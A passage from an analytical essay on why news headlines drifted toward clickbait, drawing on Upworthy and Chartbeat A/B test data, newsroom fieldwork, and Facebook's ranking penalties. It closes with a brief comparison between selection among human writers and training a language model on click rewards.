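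Withholding information past a certain point reduces clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored headlines for concreteness on a scale from 0 to 5, using earlier ratings of individual words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, and they gave the names of people, places and organizations a 5. A headline's score is the average over its words, leaving out common ones such as "the". They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests.

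In the 8.7 percent of tests where the headlines were all vague, with an average concreteness score below 2.58, the more concrete headlines drew more clicks. In the 50.9 percent of tests with an average above 3.06, the more concrete headlines drew fewer clicks. Between those averages, concreteness made no clear difference. At the vaguest extreme, the model predicts click rates of 0.91 percent for a more concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a less concrete one. At the most concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06 percent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 percent for the less concrete one.

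Selection for clicks should therefore make specific headlines vaguer and extremely vague ones more specific. This fits Koechley's theory of the half-satisfying headline. The turning point may be particular to Upworthy, whose readers may have liked vague headlines more than most readers do. The stories tested with vague headlines may also differ in other ways from those tested with concrete ones, because stories were not assigned to the two groups at random.

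### How much of a winner's lead is real

The headlines in the study by Robertson and colleagues received about 52 clicks each on average. A count of that size varies by about 7, or 14 percent, from one random group of readers to the next. Suppose that the true click rates of headlines for the same story also have a standard deviation of 14 percent of their average. Noise then accounts for half the variance in the measured differences, and the shrinkage factor is 0.5. For a headline that measured 20 percent above the average of its test,

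expected true lift = 20% × 0.5 = 10%.

With four headlines and these assumptions, the winner's measured lead over the average is about 20 percent in a typical test. An editor who reports a 20 percent improvement every time will, on average, be reporting twice the real improvement. Stopping early makes the problem worse, because a test stopped on an early lead has had few readers, so more of the lead is luck.

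Repeated tests give some idea of whether half is a realistic share. In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) studied tests that publishers ran through Chartbeat, an audience measurement company. In 4,698 cases, a publisher had tested the same set of headlines more than once. When the set had two headlines, the winner changed in 26 percent of cases. If the measured differences follow a bell curve, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between runs. About a third of the variance would then not repeat, and a 20 percent lift would shrink to about 14 percent.

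This estimate is rough, since it includes changes in the audience and the news as well as random noise. It is also probably too favourable to Upworthy, because Hagar and colleagues included only cases in which at least one run had reached a statistically clear result, while Upworthy's editors stopped tests on their own judgement. The median winner in the Chartbeat data had a measured click rate 23 percent above its test's average, and that figure needs a similar reduction.

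All of these corrections concern the true click rate, not the value to the reader. A true lift of 10 percent means 10 percent more people open the article, whether they are later glad they read it or feel cheated.

### Could anyone tell what would win?

Hagar and colleagues trained a statistical model on about 100,000 Chartbeat tests and used it to predict the winners of other tests. The model's inputs were the headline's length and words, measures of surprise and conflict, numerical representations of meaning, and the website that had run the test.

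| Headlines in the test | Correct by chance | Correct with the model | Same winner when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 56% |

The last column is a rough ceiling, because no prediction from wording alone can do better than a repeat test of the same headlines. The model got about halfway to that ceiling. Only two individual words, "here" and "this", noticeably improved its predictions. The simpler model that Gligorić and colleagues built from word categories picked the better of two Upworthy headlines 54.4 percent of the time, and 58.3 percent at best when the gap in clicks was large. Banerjee and Urminsky, in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, also found that wording affected clicks at Upworthy, but that earlier research was not a useful guide to whether a given cue would increase or reduce them.

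A journalist might do better than these models, since she knows what readers have been talking about that week, but the evidence on people is more indirect. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* examined 1,828 headlines that editors at Blendle, a Dutch service selling individual newspaper articles, had rewritten for its email newsletter. These editors continually checked how their headlines performed. They doubled the average length from 6 words to 12, which had no detectable effect on clicks. They also used more questions, and headlines with questions did worse.

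The Blendle editors were right about other things. They nearly doubled the number of pronouns and used more than four times as many words like "why" and "how", and headlines with these features did better. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* reports that click rates rose sharply when Blendle started rewriting headlines. But these comparisons were not A/B tests, so the choice of articles may explain some of the differences. The editors seem to have had a useful general sense of what worked, along with some habits that made no difference or did harm.

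In an experiment by Shulman and colleagues, members of the public chose simply written headlines more often than complex ones and recognized phrases from them better a few minutes later. Professional writers, including journalists, showed neither tendency. Writers who rely on their own reaction to a headline may therefore misjudge how the public will respond to it.

### Deliberate writing as blind variation

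Variation is blind if the drafts that people expect to succeed are no more likely to succeed than the others. In that case, the writers' intentions do not explain why one draft beat another, however hard the writers think about clicks.

How close Upworthy came to this depends on how well its editors could predict winners. The table compares ways of choosing one headline from 25 drafts. It assumes, as before, that true click rates have a standard deviation of 14 percent and that a test of four headlines adds noise of the same size. An editor's skill is the share of pairs of drafts in which she picks the one with the higher true click rate. Nobody has measured the skill of Upworthy's editors, so the values of 54 and 61 percent are taken from the two statistical models.

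| How the headline is chosen | Expected true gain over an average draft |
|---|---|
| At random | 0% |
| Editor's favourite, 54% skill | 4% |
| Editor's favourite, 61% skill | 9% |
| Random shortlist of four, then a test | 10% |
| Editor's shortlist of four (54% skill), then a test | 13% |
| Editor's shortlist of four (61% skill), then a test | 16% |

The procedure produces a gain of 10 percent even if the writers have no skill. An observer who saw headlines becoming more clickable and heard writers explain that they wrote for clicks could easily credit the gain to the writers' insight, much as Alchian's onlooker credits the travellers on the one good road.

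However, even a little skill at prediction makes a difference when choosing among 25 drafts. An editor who predicted correctly 61 percent of the time and ran no test would do nearly as well as a test run on drafts that no editor had selected. Poor prediction therefore makes deliberate writing behave somewhat like blind variation, but the writers' judgement would be irrelevant only if their skill were very close to chance. The table also omits the writers' influence on the drafts themselves. If the writers believed in teasing, all 25 drafts might tease, and testing them would not show how a plain headline would have performed.

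### Did the writers improve?

Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy stories published later in the period had lower click rates, with the odds of a click about 27 percent lower for each standard deviation in time. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new to readers. This could hide any improvement the writers made by learning from their tests, if readers tired of the style faster than the writers got better at it. A change in who visited the site could have the same effect.

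Individual writers could also learn little from the tests. Under the assumptions above, the measured click rates of two headlines for the same story typically differ by about 28 percent, and half of that variance is noise. A negative word adds only 2.3 percent, so a writer would need about 600 comparisons before the average advantage of negative words reached twice its standard error. Upworthy had enough tests to find such a rule, but a writer who noticed that her last three winners contained a negative word had learned almost nothing. Hagar and colleagues warn that newsrooms tend to treat test results as objective, and that ineffective ways of writing can spread when journalists misread the results.

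Writers may have picked up larger patterns that word counts don't capture. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suggest that Upworthy's writers may have learned from past tests and so left some kinds of headline untried. Yet in half of the tests the researchers analysed, the headlines were more concrete than was best for clicks. The writers either had not discovered that less concrete headlines would get more clicks, or knew this and chose not to write them.

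Other publishers copied the style of Upworthy's most widely spread stories. Matias and colleagues recount that in March 2015, before Facebook's 2016 changes against such headlines, Koechley apologized that "we kind of broke the internet last year". The copying passed the style of winning headlines on to later ones, a form of inheritance that a single test lacks. Competitors saw mainly the headlines that had won and spread, and could imitate them without knowing which 24 drafts had failed or by how much.

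The archive cannot show whether people at Upworthy learned, because it does not record who wrote each headline. The Washington Post's test records, which Shulman and colleagues used to study simple wording, include each headline's author. Researchers could use them to follow individual writers from test to test and see whether their first drafts improved.

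## Journalists in newsrooms that count clicks

Test records can show that a writer's headlines changed, but not whether she was acting on a theory, following an editor's instruction or slipping into a habit. Several researchers have observed newsrooms or interviewed journalists to learn how they respond to traffic numbers. This fieldwork dates from 2011 onward, when live traffic figures were already spreading, so it offers no direct comparison with newsrooms that did not yet count clicks.

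### What journalists say and what they do

In *When it comes to chasing clicks* (2014), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared what online journalists in the United States and France said about their work with what they did at their computers. She eventually conducted 101 interviews and spent more than 500 hours observing eight newsrooms in New York and Paris (Christin and Petre, *Making Peace with Metrics*, 2020). Many writers told her that they did not care about page views, yet they almost always checked whether their own articles were among the ten most read. Some who resisted their editors' demands for traffic published a clickbait piece every five articles to "reset the scale". Such a writer might sincerely tell an interviewer that she opposes clickbait, even though a fifth of her articles are clickbait.

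Christin also followed journalists at one American and one French site that used the same software. Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* reports that the French writers were far more preoccupied with clicks, even though the French state heavily subsidizes the news media. They took clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate. The American writers treated clicks as a technical game separate from their professional identity, while their editors felt responsible for the site's commercial success. Writers can therefore want clicks for reasons other than money. Because the study covered only one site in each country, the contrast may come from differences between the two organisations rather than from national culture.

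### Gawker, The New York Times and their dashboard

In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) studied two newsrooms at opposite extremes and Chartbeat, the company that supplied both with traffic data. She observed Chartbeat's offices from August 2013 to January 2014 and interviewed 16 of its employees. She also conducted 30 interviews at Gawker Media, a network of blogs, and 23 at The New York Times.

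Chartbeat designed its dashboard partly to make journalists feel good. A dial shows how many people are on the site at that moment, but the needle stops at the limit the client has paid for. A client with a limit of 2,000 told Chartbeat that when the dial neared its maximum, her team liked to imagine that the real number was 2,450 or even 5,150. Journalists who learn from such a dial can see clearly that a story has succeeded, but have only a vague idea of how well.

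At Gawker, one screen ranked the most popular stories across all the company's sites, and another ranked writers by the visitors they had brought in over the past 30 days. The company also calculated each writer's salary cost per thousand visitors and expected it to stay at or below $20. A writer who earned $5,000 a month therefore had to attract at least 250,000 visitors a month. Writers who stayed above $20 for long risked dismissal, and those who wanted a raise had to increase their traffic roughly in proportion.

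Gawker's writers repeated what had worked. When a short post about the end of a popular television series drew more readers than expected, the site's editor ordered a follow-up for the morning after the final episode and told the writer that its content did not matter. Writers could list subjects that usually did well, such as an unhinged letter from a bride, but nearly all could also name posts whose traffic had surprised them. Many sites responded by publishing as often as possible, which one writer compared to buying more lottery tickets. This strategy requires little insight into readers, because a writer who cannot predict hits can still produce about twice as many by doubling her output, and she and others can then imitate them.

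At The New York Times, editors could generally see traffic figures and reporters could not. Staff told Petre that access was restricted because reporters might abandon their news judgement for popular subjects or misread the data. Page-one placement counted in a reporter's yearly evaluation, but online traffic did not. When editors used the figures at all, they seemed to do so mainly to confirm decisions they had already made.

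The newspaper's headlines still followed the general drift that Nickl and colleagues measured. Reporters who could not see clicks had little chance to learn from them, so trial and error by individual reporters is unlikely to explain the drift there, at least for the years of Petre's fieldwork. The drift may instead have come from the editors, who saw some figures and traditionally write a newspaper's headlines, from imitation of other sites, or from the arrival of new staff.

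### The people who run headline tests

Newsrooms that test headlines often put one person in charge of the testing tool. In *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) call these people optimizers. They interviewed ten people involved in such work, nine at publishers and one at a company that sells testing software. Five of the nine publishers had a formal testing system, and the others adjusted headlines informally or were still building one.

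The interviewees agreed closely on what makes a good headline. They recommended a conversational tone, striking quotes and numbers, "how" or "why" at the start of explanatory headlines, and the names of important people and organisations. One described testing as a way to train junior writers, who would learn from the results to find a stronger angle before starting a story. Writers trained this way carry the style of headlines that won past tests into later ones.

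Eight of the ten disliked clickbait and described it as a trend that publishers had abandoned after readers turned against it. But two of their recommendations, a conversational tone and question words, match features whose rise Nickl and colleagues counted as part of the drift. Their advice to name people works against the curiosity gap. An editor who followed all of this advice could believe she was moving away from clickbait and still add to the measured change in wording.

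Several interviewees had begun to test less, partly because they thought they had found stable rules. In the Chartbeat tests that Hagar and colleagues later analysed, a headline's wording only weakly predicted whether it won, so some of these rules may have come from chance results. Test results still helped staff persuade editors. One optimizer said that with data she could insist on a photograph of a puppy over one of a baby without seeming to challenge the editor's judgement.

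Only one interviewee mentioned writers who deliberately exploited the tests. Some reporters had told this person that they wrote very clickbaity headlines to win, because the winner got more views on the site's feed. Editors could veto a headline they considered inaccurate. In most newsrooms they also decided whether to use the winner, but in two the system published it automatically. The study relied on people who supervised testing, so it provides little evidence of how common this behaviour was among writers.

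### Success without trying

Crime reporters often get high traffic without trying to. *Clickbait Crime News?* (Ben-Menachem, 2026) is based on interviews with 58 crime journalists, ten of them editors, in 40 local US newsrooms. One court reporter, called Robert in the paper, had worked at a newspaper that tied pay to page views. He saw colleagues compromise their integrity, but he never had to, because readers clicked on court stories anyway. A police reporter in a newsroom with quotas spent little energy on the numbers while her colleagues worried about layoffs.

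This is close to the situation Alchian described, in which people succeed by a standard they did not aim at. If Robert's newspaper had dismissed the staff with the fewest page views, it would have kept more reporters like him, and none of them would have had to change how they wrote. Ben-Menachem has no personnel records showing whether any newspaper did this. Robert's advantage came from his subject and not from the wording of his headlines, so his case supports selection among writers more than selection for clickbait.

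The reporters' freedom depended partly on their editors. One editor, Elizabeth, had traffic goals for each reporter but knew that talking to them about 200,000 clicks a month would go badly. She assigned stories that she expected to draw clicks and left room for subjects the reporters cared about. A reporter on her desk could honestly deny working for clicks, because Elizabeth had already considered them. Interviews with reporters alone would understate how much newsrooms deliberately optimize for clicks. Another reporter, Linda, recalled an editor at an earlier job who had pushed "awful headlines" for clicks, and she was not proud that the stories carried her name.

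Editors also used traffic figures to decide what to stop covering, including car crashes, property crimes and nonfatal shootings. At one newspaper, a court reporter wrote roughly two stories a week, which together drew perhaps 1,500 views. Managers ended the beat and moved the reporter to a grant-funded one. This was selection by clicks, but the managers did it knowingly, and they were selecting which subjects to cover. Ben-Menachem excluded most outlets with strongly partisan readers or low professional standards, and journalists at those outlets may behave differently.

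### Changed behaviour or changed staff

A newsroom that starts to reward clicks can get more clickbait because its writers change or because different people work there. Economists also have to tell these two causes apart when a company changes how it pays workers. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) studied the switch from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay workers for each unit they complete, at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows. Output per worker rose by 44 percent.

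Lazear had records for individual workers, so he could compare each person's output under both pay systems. About half of the gain came from the incentive effect, as workers produced more than they had before. Much of the rest came from sorting, as piece rates helped the company attract productive workers and perhaps keep them. If Lazear had seen only the company's average, he could have credited the whole gain to harder work.

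Researchers could answer the same question about headlines with records of this kind. Suppose a newsroom of ten writers starts paying them by the click, and four of them leave and are replaced by recruits. Suppose also that all the writers, old and new, produce the same number of headlines.

| Writers | Number | Clickbait before | Clickbait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 6 | 20% | 30% |
| Left | 4 | 10% | |
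| Joined | 4 | | 40% |
| Whole newsroom | 10 | 16% | 34% |

The newsroom's clickbait share rises by 18 points, but the writers who stayed changed by only 10. If the new pay raises everyone's share by 10 points, the recruits would have written 30 percent clickbait under the old salaries. That is 20 points more than the writers they replaced, so turnover accounts for

4/10 × 20 = 8 points.

The calculation depends on recruits responding to pay as the others do. It also attributes to the new pay the effects of anything else that influenced the six stayers over the same months, such as a new dashboard or a change in readers' habits. A publisher could deal with the second problem by introducing the pay scheme in randomly chosen newsrooms first and comparing them with the rest.

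Lazear also tested the prediction that differences between workers grow under piece rates. If the same happened among headline writers, those willing to tease would tease more while others held back. This wider spread would also make each round of dismissals shift the average more, according to the breeding formula used earlier.

The documented cases of newsrooms paying or evaluating journalists by traffic show changes in both staff and incentives, but none lets us separate their effects. At a newspaper where several of Ben-Menachem's interviewees had worked, managers laid off a quarter of the newsroom in 2012 to make room for audience engagement positions. They also tied raises to targets such as three posts a day, so staff and incentives changed together. Robert, one of the interviewees, remembered his own newspaper as "bleeding millennials" under its pay scheme, but he did not say whether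 the writers who left had been drawing fewer clicks than those who stayed.

Petre points out that people who applied to Gawker, got hired and stayed were unlikely to find traffic pressure unbearable, and almost everyone she asked said the job required being competitive. Some writers left for established publications and then came back. Comparing Gawker with The New York Times therefore mixes the effect of the ranking screens with differences between the people who chose each employer.

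One of Gawker's experiments comes closer to isolating behaviour. Christin and Petre recount that in 2012 the editor of Gawker.com assigned a different writer each day to post whatever would draw the most traffic, which freed the others to work on more substantial stories. The same people could write for clicks one day and for other reasons the next, so turnover cannot explain the switch. The writers also probably did not need months of feedback to understand what the editor wanted.

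Pressure for traffic can also drive people out. After a private equity firm bought Gawker's successor company in 2019, the new chief executive told editors he expected page views to quadruple. At the sports site Deadspin, the executive editor resigned and the owners fired her replacement for resisting. The rest of the editorial staff quit within days. At LaPlace, Christin's pseudonym for a Parisian site, the editors announced in 2012 that they would evaluate writers by traffic. Most of the staff eventually left, and the site shrank from fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 to four in 2018.

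Such departures remove people who object to chasing clicks, and their replacements may object less. But Deadspin's traffic fell sharply after the walkout, and LaPlace shrank to a section of its parent company's website. An outlet that loses its staff this way may move toward clickbait and still add less to the industry's total, because it publishes less or has fewer readers.

### Learning from feedback

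In Lazear's split, the incentive part of a headline change would include both deliberate optimization and trial-and-error learning. Both happen within one person, and the newsroom studies rarely separate them. A Gawker writer who lists the subjects that do well has a conscious rule, but she may have learned it by trial and error. Interviews are a poor way to find habits that writers haven't noticed.

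The feedback is also hard to learn from. Ben-Menachem found that reporters who knew a lot about traffic data often concluded that page views were mostly beyond their control, because a link on Reddit or a place on Google's front page could matter more than the reporting. People still drew lessons from single successes. After a reporter's video of a dancing police officer spread widely in 2014, one newspaper required its staff to look for another dancing officer every year.

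The evidence on social media users is more direct. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later, and two experiments with 240 participants in total supported the idea that feedback contributes to this. In networks where outrage was already common, users were less sensitive to feedback on their own posts. The researchers suggest that these users were following the norms they saw around them.

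How far this applies to journalists depends on the job. A Twitter user chooses her own words and sees the response to each post. A reporter at The New York Times in Petre's study could not see her traffic, and an editor might have written the headline. A Gawker writer was much more like the Twitter user, except that her salary also depended on the response. The finding about norms may apply more widely, since a recruit in a newsroom with an established style can copy her colleagues' headlines without any feedback on her own.

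Randomized headline tests could show whether headlines in one newsroom changed through learning or by one of the other routes. Two headlines that readers like equally will rarely get the same number of clicks, so one usually wins by luck. A writer who learns by trial and error should use more questions after a question headline wins this way. A writer with a firm theory should change less, and a new house rule should change everyone's headlines at about the same time. The Washington Post's test records might allow such a comparison.

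### Professional norms and subscriptions

Many journalists had reasons to ignore metrics and some freedom to do so. Ben-Menachem found signs in 24 of his 58 interviews that the journalist avoided metrics altogether, and in 21 that the journalist put professional judgement above them. In 18, the journalist had made metrics part of the work. Many journalists did more than one of these things, and Ben-Menachem advises caution about the counts because he did not ask everyone the same questions.

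Reporters and editors expected stories about jails and prisons to draw few readers but often published them anyway. One editor who did so headed the desk with the best traffic in his newsroom, so he could run some unpopular stories. Elsewhere, a managing editor rejected such coverage because he thought nobody cared about prisoners. Professional norms thus protected unpopular stories best where other stories brought in enough clicks or an editor agreed that the subject mattered.

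Between 2015 and 2020, American news publishers increasingly put articles behind paywalls and counted subscriptions as a measure of success. Editors told Ben-Menachem that routine crime stories brought in few subscribers, while investigations and profiles of victims brought in more. Reporters found this measure easier to accept than page views because it rewarded work they already valued. An outlet that depends on subscribers may also lose money if misleading headlines make them cancel, although the interviews do not test this.

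The shift to subscriptions came too late to prevent most of the drift, because headlines had been getting longer since 2000, well before most of these paywalls. Subscriptions also didn't remove the reward for clicks. Some newsrooms still used page views to measure how well stories brought in new readers, and subscriptions to measure how many of those readers later paid. A reader has to open an article before its depth can persuade her to subscribe, so a publisher that depends on subscriptions can still have a reason to write teasing headlines.

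## Facebook's penalties for clickbait and how outlets responded

Publishers that depended on clicks got many of them from Facebook. The traffic it sent to media sites almost tripled in the year to October 2013, according to *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (Kacholia and Ji, 2013). Facebook's News Feed shows each user a ranked list of posts, so a change in the ranking rule alters the reward for clickbait at every outlet at about the same time.

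Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment. If outlets have fixed styles, a penalty for clickbait should shrink the outlets that use it most, but no outlet should change its wording. Similarly, when the petrol stations in Alchian's illustration move to another road, different travellers get through although none has changed route. If outlets write for clicks on purpose, they should change style soon after Facebook announces the penalty. Outlets that learn by trial and error should also change, but only after their teasing posts start to do badly.

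### What Facebook changed

In December 2013, Kacholia and Ji announced that Facebook would show "high quality" articles more prominently in the feed and meme photos less prominently. They did not mention headlines that withhold information.

Facebook made its first change aimed at clickbait in August 2014. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained in *News Feed FYI* that teasing posts drew many clicks, so the ranking showed them to still more people. But when Facebook surveyed users, 80 percent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook therefore began to consider whether people came straight back after clicking a link, and how many of those who clicked also liked, shared or commented on the post. These signals reflect an article's value to the reader more closely than clicks do. Neither measures the headline's wording, so an outlet could keep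 a teasing headline if the article satisfied the people who opened it.

Two years later Facebook began targeting the wording of headlines. Its staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated its content. A program then identified phrases common in those headlines and absent from others, much as a spam filter does. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, wrote that links from Pages (the public accounts of organisations) and web domains that consistently posted clickbait would appear lower in the feed. An outlet that often used clickbait could therefore lose readers even for its plain headlines, while one that used it occasionally might avoid the penalty. Facebook promised to lift the penalty from any Page that stopped, which makes sense only if it expected that outlets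 could change.

In May 2017 Facebook began to judge individual posts as well, and to detect headlines that withhold information separately from those that exaggerate. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) also said the company was starting to test the system in more languages.

### Upworthy's decline

More than half of Upworthy's fall in traffic had happened by January 2014, seven months before Facebook announced its first penalty for clickbait. Figures that Upworthy gave NPR for *Upworthy was one of the hottest sites ever* (2017) show monthly visitors falling from a peak of 87 million to 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January and about 20 million by November 2014. Munger (2019), in *All the News That's Fit to Click*, attributes the collapse of Upworthy's business to a Facebook penalty for deceptive headlines, which he says was announced in November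 2013, less than a year before the collapse. Facebook's own announcements do not support that date.

The December change may still have hurt Upworthy. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* cites estimates from the audience measurement company comScore that traffic between November and January fell by 51 percent at Upworthy, 47 percent at Elite Daily (another viral site), and 16 percent at the Huffington Post. But Business Insider found one big viral publisher that escaped the decline, and Poynter (2014) reported that the magazine Mental Floss appeared to have gained from the new ranking. Facebook seems to have moved readers among viral sites, and nothing in its announcement suggests that it ranked those sites by how much information their headlines withheld.

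November was also Upworthy's best month, and traffic often falls after a record month. Koechley pointed out that more people visited in December and January than in October. When traffic kept falling that spring, his fellow founder Eli Pariser blamed Upworthy, not Facebook, according to Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). The founders had an interest in playing down how much they depended on another company's ranking, so their denials are weak evidence.

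Upworthy then deliberately changed direction. In 2015 it let go some writers who did not suit the new approach, hired about five others and dropped the job title "curator" (Fortune, 2015). It later moved into video, which Facebook was favouring in the News Feed. By the time Nieman Lab described that move, the website's visitors had fallen by more than half in a year.

The case doesn't fit either prediction neatly. A heavy user of clickbait lost most of its audience, as expected under selection among outlets, but much of the loss came before the penalty. The company also adapted, but only after more than a year of decline, and partly by replacing writers.

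### A market that is cheap to enter

Munger uses Upworthy to illustrate a theory of online news, which he bases on the economist William Baumol's idea of a contestable market. In such a market, firms can enter and leave freely, newcomers have the same technology as established firms, and no firm has to make investments it cannot recover. Baumol had airlines in mind. If an incumbent charges too much, an entrepreneur rents a few planes, undercuts it, and leaves with the profits once the incumbent lowers its fares. Baumol called this "hit-and-run" competition, and the threat of it can be enough to keep incumbents from overcharging.

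Online news came close to these conditions in the 2010s. A publisher needed only a website, some freelancers and a Facebook Page. Building a reputation had once been the main unrecoverable cost, but Munger argues that readers increasingly judged a story by how many people, and which of their friends, had shared it. Stories on Facebook also competed individually rather than as part of a newspaper, so a dull but reliable outlet could not count on its other articles to bring readers in.

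Because new sites are cheap to start, selection among outlets is much faster than the replacement of writers in a newsroom. Sites can appear with whatever style currently ranks well and vanish when the ranking changes, without any existing outlet changing how it writes. Munger's clearest example is Demand Media, which paid inexpert freelancers to write articles on newly popular search terms. When Google began to penalize junk websites in 2011, the company lost almost half its valuation within two weeks.

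Munger recounts how teenagers in Veles, Macedonia, switched from health websites to websites about American politics and tried left-leaning content before finding that Trump stories did best on Facebook. The industry's output changed as new sites entered, as in Alchian's account, but the people behind those sites chose what to offer by looking at what had worked.

Munger acknowledges that he presents no new data. His theory also fits established newspapers less well, because they have reputations to lose and cannot quickly cut staff. Their response to Facebook's penalties is therefore a better test of whether outlets that stay in the market change their style.

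### German newspapers under two penalties

*Clickbait news and algorithmic curation* (Lischka and Garz, 2023, *New Media & Society*) tracks 37 such newspapers. It covers everything they posted on Facebook and Twitter from January 2013 to June 2017, over two million messages. The sample contains the same outlets throughout, so outlets joining or leaving cannot produce a trend.

Jönköping University's *Fascinating discovery* (2021) describes the newspapers' dilemma as how much clickbait they can use without annoying readers. Lischka and Garz model this as a game in which outlets don't know how much clickbait readers will tolerate. Each outlet chooses an amount, watches how many likes and shares it gets, and adjusts. Lischka and Garz compare this to a food maker who keeps adding a cheaper ingredient without knowing when customers will notice. Outlets also watch and respond to one another. Facebook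 acts as a regulator in the game when it penalizes clickbait.

To measure clickbait, the researchers had German speakers label random samples of 20,000 Facebook posts and 20,000 tweets, without showing them the outlet or the date. The labellers counted exaggeration as clickbait, as well as withholding information. For each platform, the researchers trained a statistical model on the labels, using words, punctuation and similar features. The model estimated the probability that every message was clickbait, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each outlet and month.

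The average share of clickbait on Facebook rose from about 5 percent in 2013 to a peak of about 7 percent toward the end of 2016. The outlets differed widely, from 2 percent at the regional paper Freie Presse to 28 percent at the magazine Focus. The trend continued as before after the 2014 penalty and turned downward after the 2016 penalty, but clickbait stayed above its level from before the first penalty. Lischka and Garz suggest that the signals Facebook used in 2014 were too crude to identify clickbait, so outlets may not have lost any visibility, and that the labelled headlines it used in 2016 worked better.

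One problem with that explanation is that if Facebook only started testing its phrase system in other languages in May 2017, the system probably didn't cover German headlines during most of the downturn. Reading time, the signal Facebook introduced in 2014, works in any language, but the outlets did not respond to it. German editors may have read about the 2016 penalty and deliberately cut back on clickbait as a precaution before it reached them. The downturn may also have had some other cause. Clickbait on Twitter, which had no such penalty, stayed fairly steady, but Lischka and Garz analysed the two platforms separately and did not test whether their trends diverged after the announcement.

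The newspapers also seem to have followed one another. On Facebook, outlets that used more clickbait than the median in one month tended to use less in the next, and those below the median tended to use more. Some of this may be chance, since an outlet that uses an unusual amount of clickbait in March will tend to use less in April even if it ignores its rivals. The tendency weakened after both penalties. Lischka and Garz read this as a sign that outlets had begun to make their own choices instead of following the common standard.

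Lischka and Garz estimate that likes and shares peaked when about 21 percent of an outlet's Facebook posts were clickbait. Most of the newspapers stayed far below that level. They may have held back out of professional pride, as Lischka and Garz suggest, or they may not have known that more clickbait would bring more reactions. Either way, the market had not pushed them to the level that would have maximized likes and shares.

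### One story, two headlines

A newspaper usually publishes a story under one headline on its website and promotes it with a short text on social media. Comparing the two shows how an outlet presents the same article to different audiences at about the same time. In *How-to Present News on Social Media*, Park, Kwak and colleagues (2020) compared headlines with tweets from 2018 for eight American and British outlets, four with print or broadcast editions and four that existed only online. They used a neural network trained on hand-labelled headlines to classify each headline and tweet as clickbait or plain.

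| Outlet | Plain headlines that became clickbait tweets | Clickbait headlines that became plain tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| The Economist | 33.3% | 38.1% |
| CNN | 30.1% | 22.2% |
| Fox News | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| **Average, print or broadcast** | **25.4%** | **24.8%** |
| HuffPost | 47.4% | 16.7% |
| ClickHole | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Upworthy | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| BuzzFeed | 33.3% | 5.4% |
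| **Average, online only** | **26.1%** | **6.8%** |

The outlets with print or broadcast editions thus turned about a quarter of their plain headlines into clickbait tweets, and about a quarter of their clickbait headlines into plain ones. This increased the total amount of clickbait because these outlets had more plain headlines to begin with. For example, if 800 of 1,000 headlines are plain, about 203 of them become clickbait and 50 of the other 200 become plain, so the number of clickbait items rises from 200 to 353. Some of the changes in both directions may be classification errors. The network was trained on headlines, and may have misclassified some tweets as clickbait because of their chattier tone.

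The New York Times can give a story a plain headline on its website and a teasing one on Twitter the same day. Someone at the newspaper wrote a second version for a second audience, which looks like deliberate optimization. If the market were only choosing among outlets with fixed styles, the newspaper would sound much the same in both places. Closures and staff turnover over the years also can't explain a difference between headlines published on the same day.

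The choice may not take much insight. Park and colleagues say social media managers rely on experience and educated guesses, which leaves room for trial and error on each platform. The newspaper may also have hired a specialist to write its tweets because she already wrote that way, or the writer may just follow Twitter's conventions.

To see whether rewriting headlines for Twitter brought more likes, Park and colleagues compared each clickbait tweet with plain tweets from the same outlet about similar articles. For plain headlines at The New York Times, a clickbait tweet brought about 70 more likes on average than a plain one. At ClickHole, a parody of clickbait sites, it brought about 94 fewer. The Economist gained likes both from making plain headlines more teasing and from making teasing headlines plainer, as would be expected if its staff knew which stories suited which treatment. But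 the matching used only the text of the articles, and an editor may save her best tweets for stories she expects to do well for other reasons. The study also did not measure clicks, which can differ from likes.

### Clickbait published and clickbait seen

A penalty lowers a post in the feed, so it can change what readers see even if nobody writes differently. Suppose two outlets publish 100 posts each, of which 10 are clickbait at the first and 50 at the second, and each post gets 1,000 views. Clickbait accounts for 30 percent of views. If Facebook cuts the views of every clickbait post to 250 and neither outlet changes what it publishes, that share drops to about 10 percent, and the second outlet loses more than a third of its views.

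Upworthy's visitor numbers measure its audience, so a fall in them cannot show that its writers had changed. The German data do not have this problem, because Lischka and Garz collected the posts regardless of how many people Facebook showed them to. But the German data have a different problem, because writers can avoid phrases that a filter has learned to detect and still withhold the main fact in new words. A researcher's model that also relies largely on wording could then show a decline in clickbait that readers would not notice.

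Lower visibility can still change what writers do later, if they see that their teasing posts get fewer likes and stop writing them. This effect appears to have been weak among the German newspapers. An outlet's clickbait collected about 4,700 likes and shares a month on Facebook, and Lischka and Garz estimate that 100,000 more would raise the following month's clickbait by 1.4 percentage points, so losing all 4,700 would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. If the newspapers did respond to Facebook in 2016, they were probably responding to something other than likes, such as visits to their websites or the announcement itself.

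## Selecting among many writers compared with training one model

Facebook could change the reward for clickbait, but it could not control how each outlet responded. A developer who changes the score used to train a language model also decides how the model adjusts to it. The two processes can still arrive at exactly the same mix of headlines, because in both, whatever draws more clicks becomes more common. Differences arise mostly because outlets and writers are separate, while every headline from a model depends on the same parameters.

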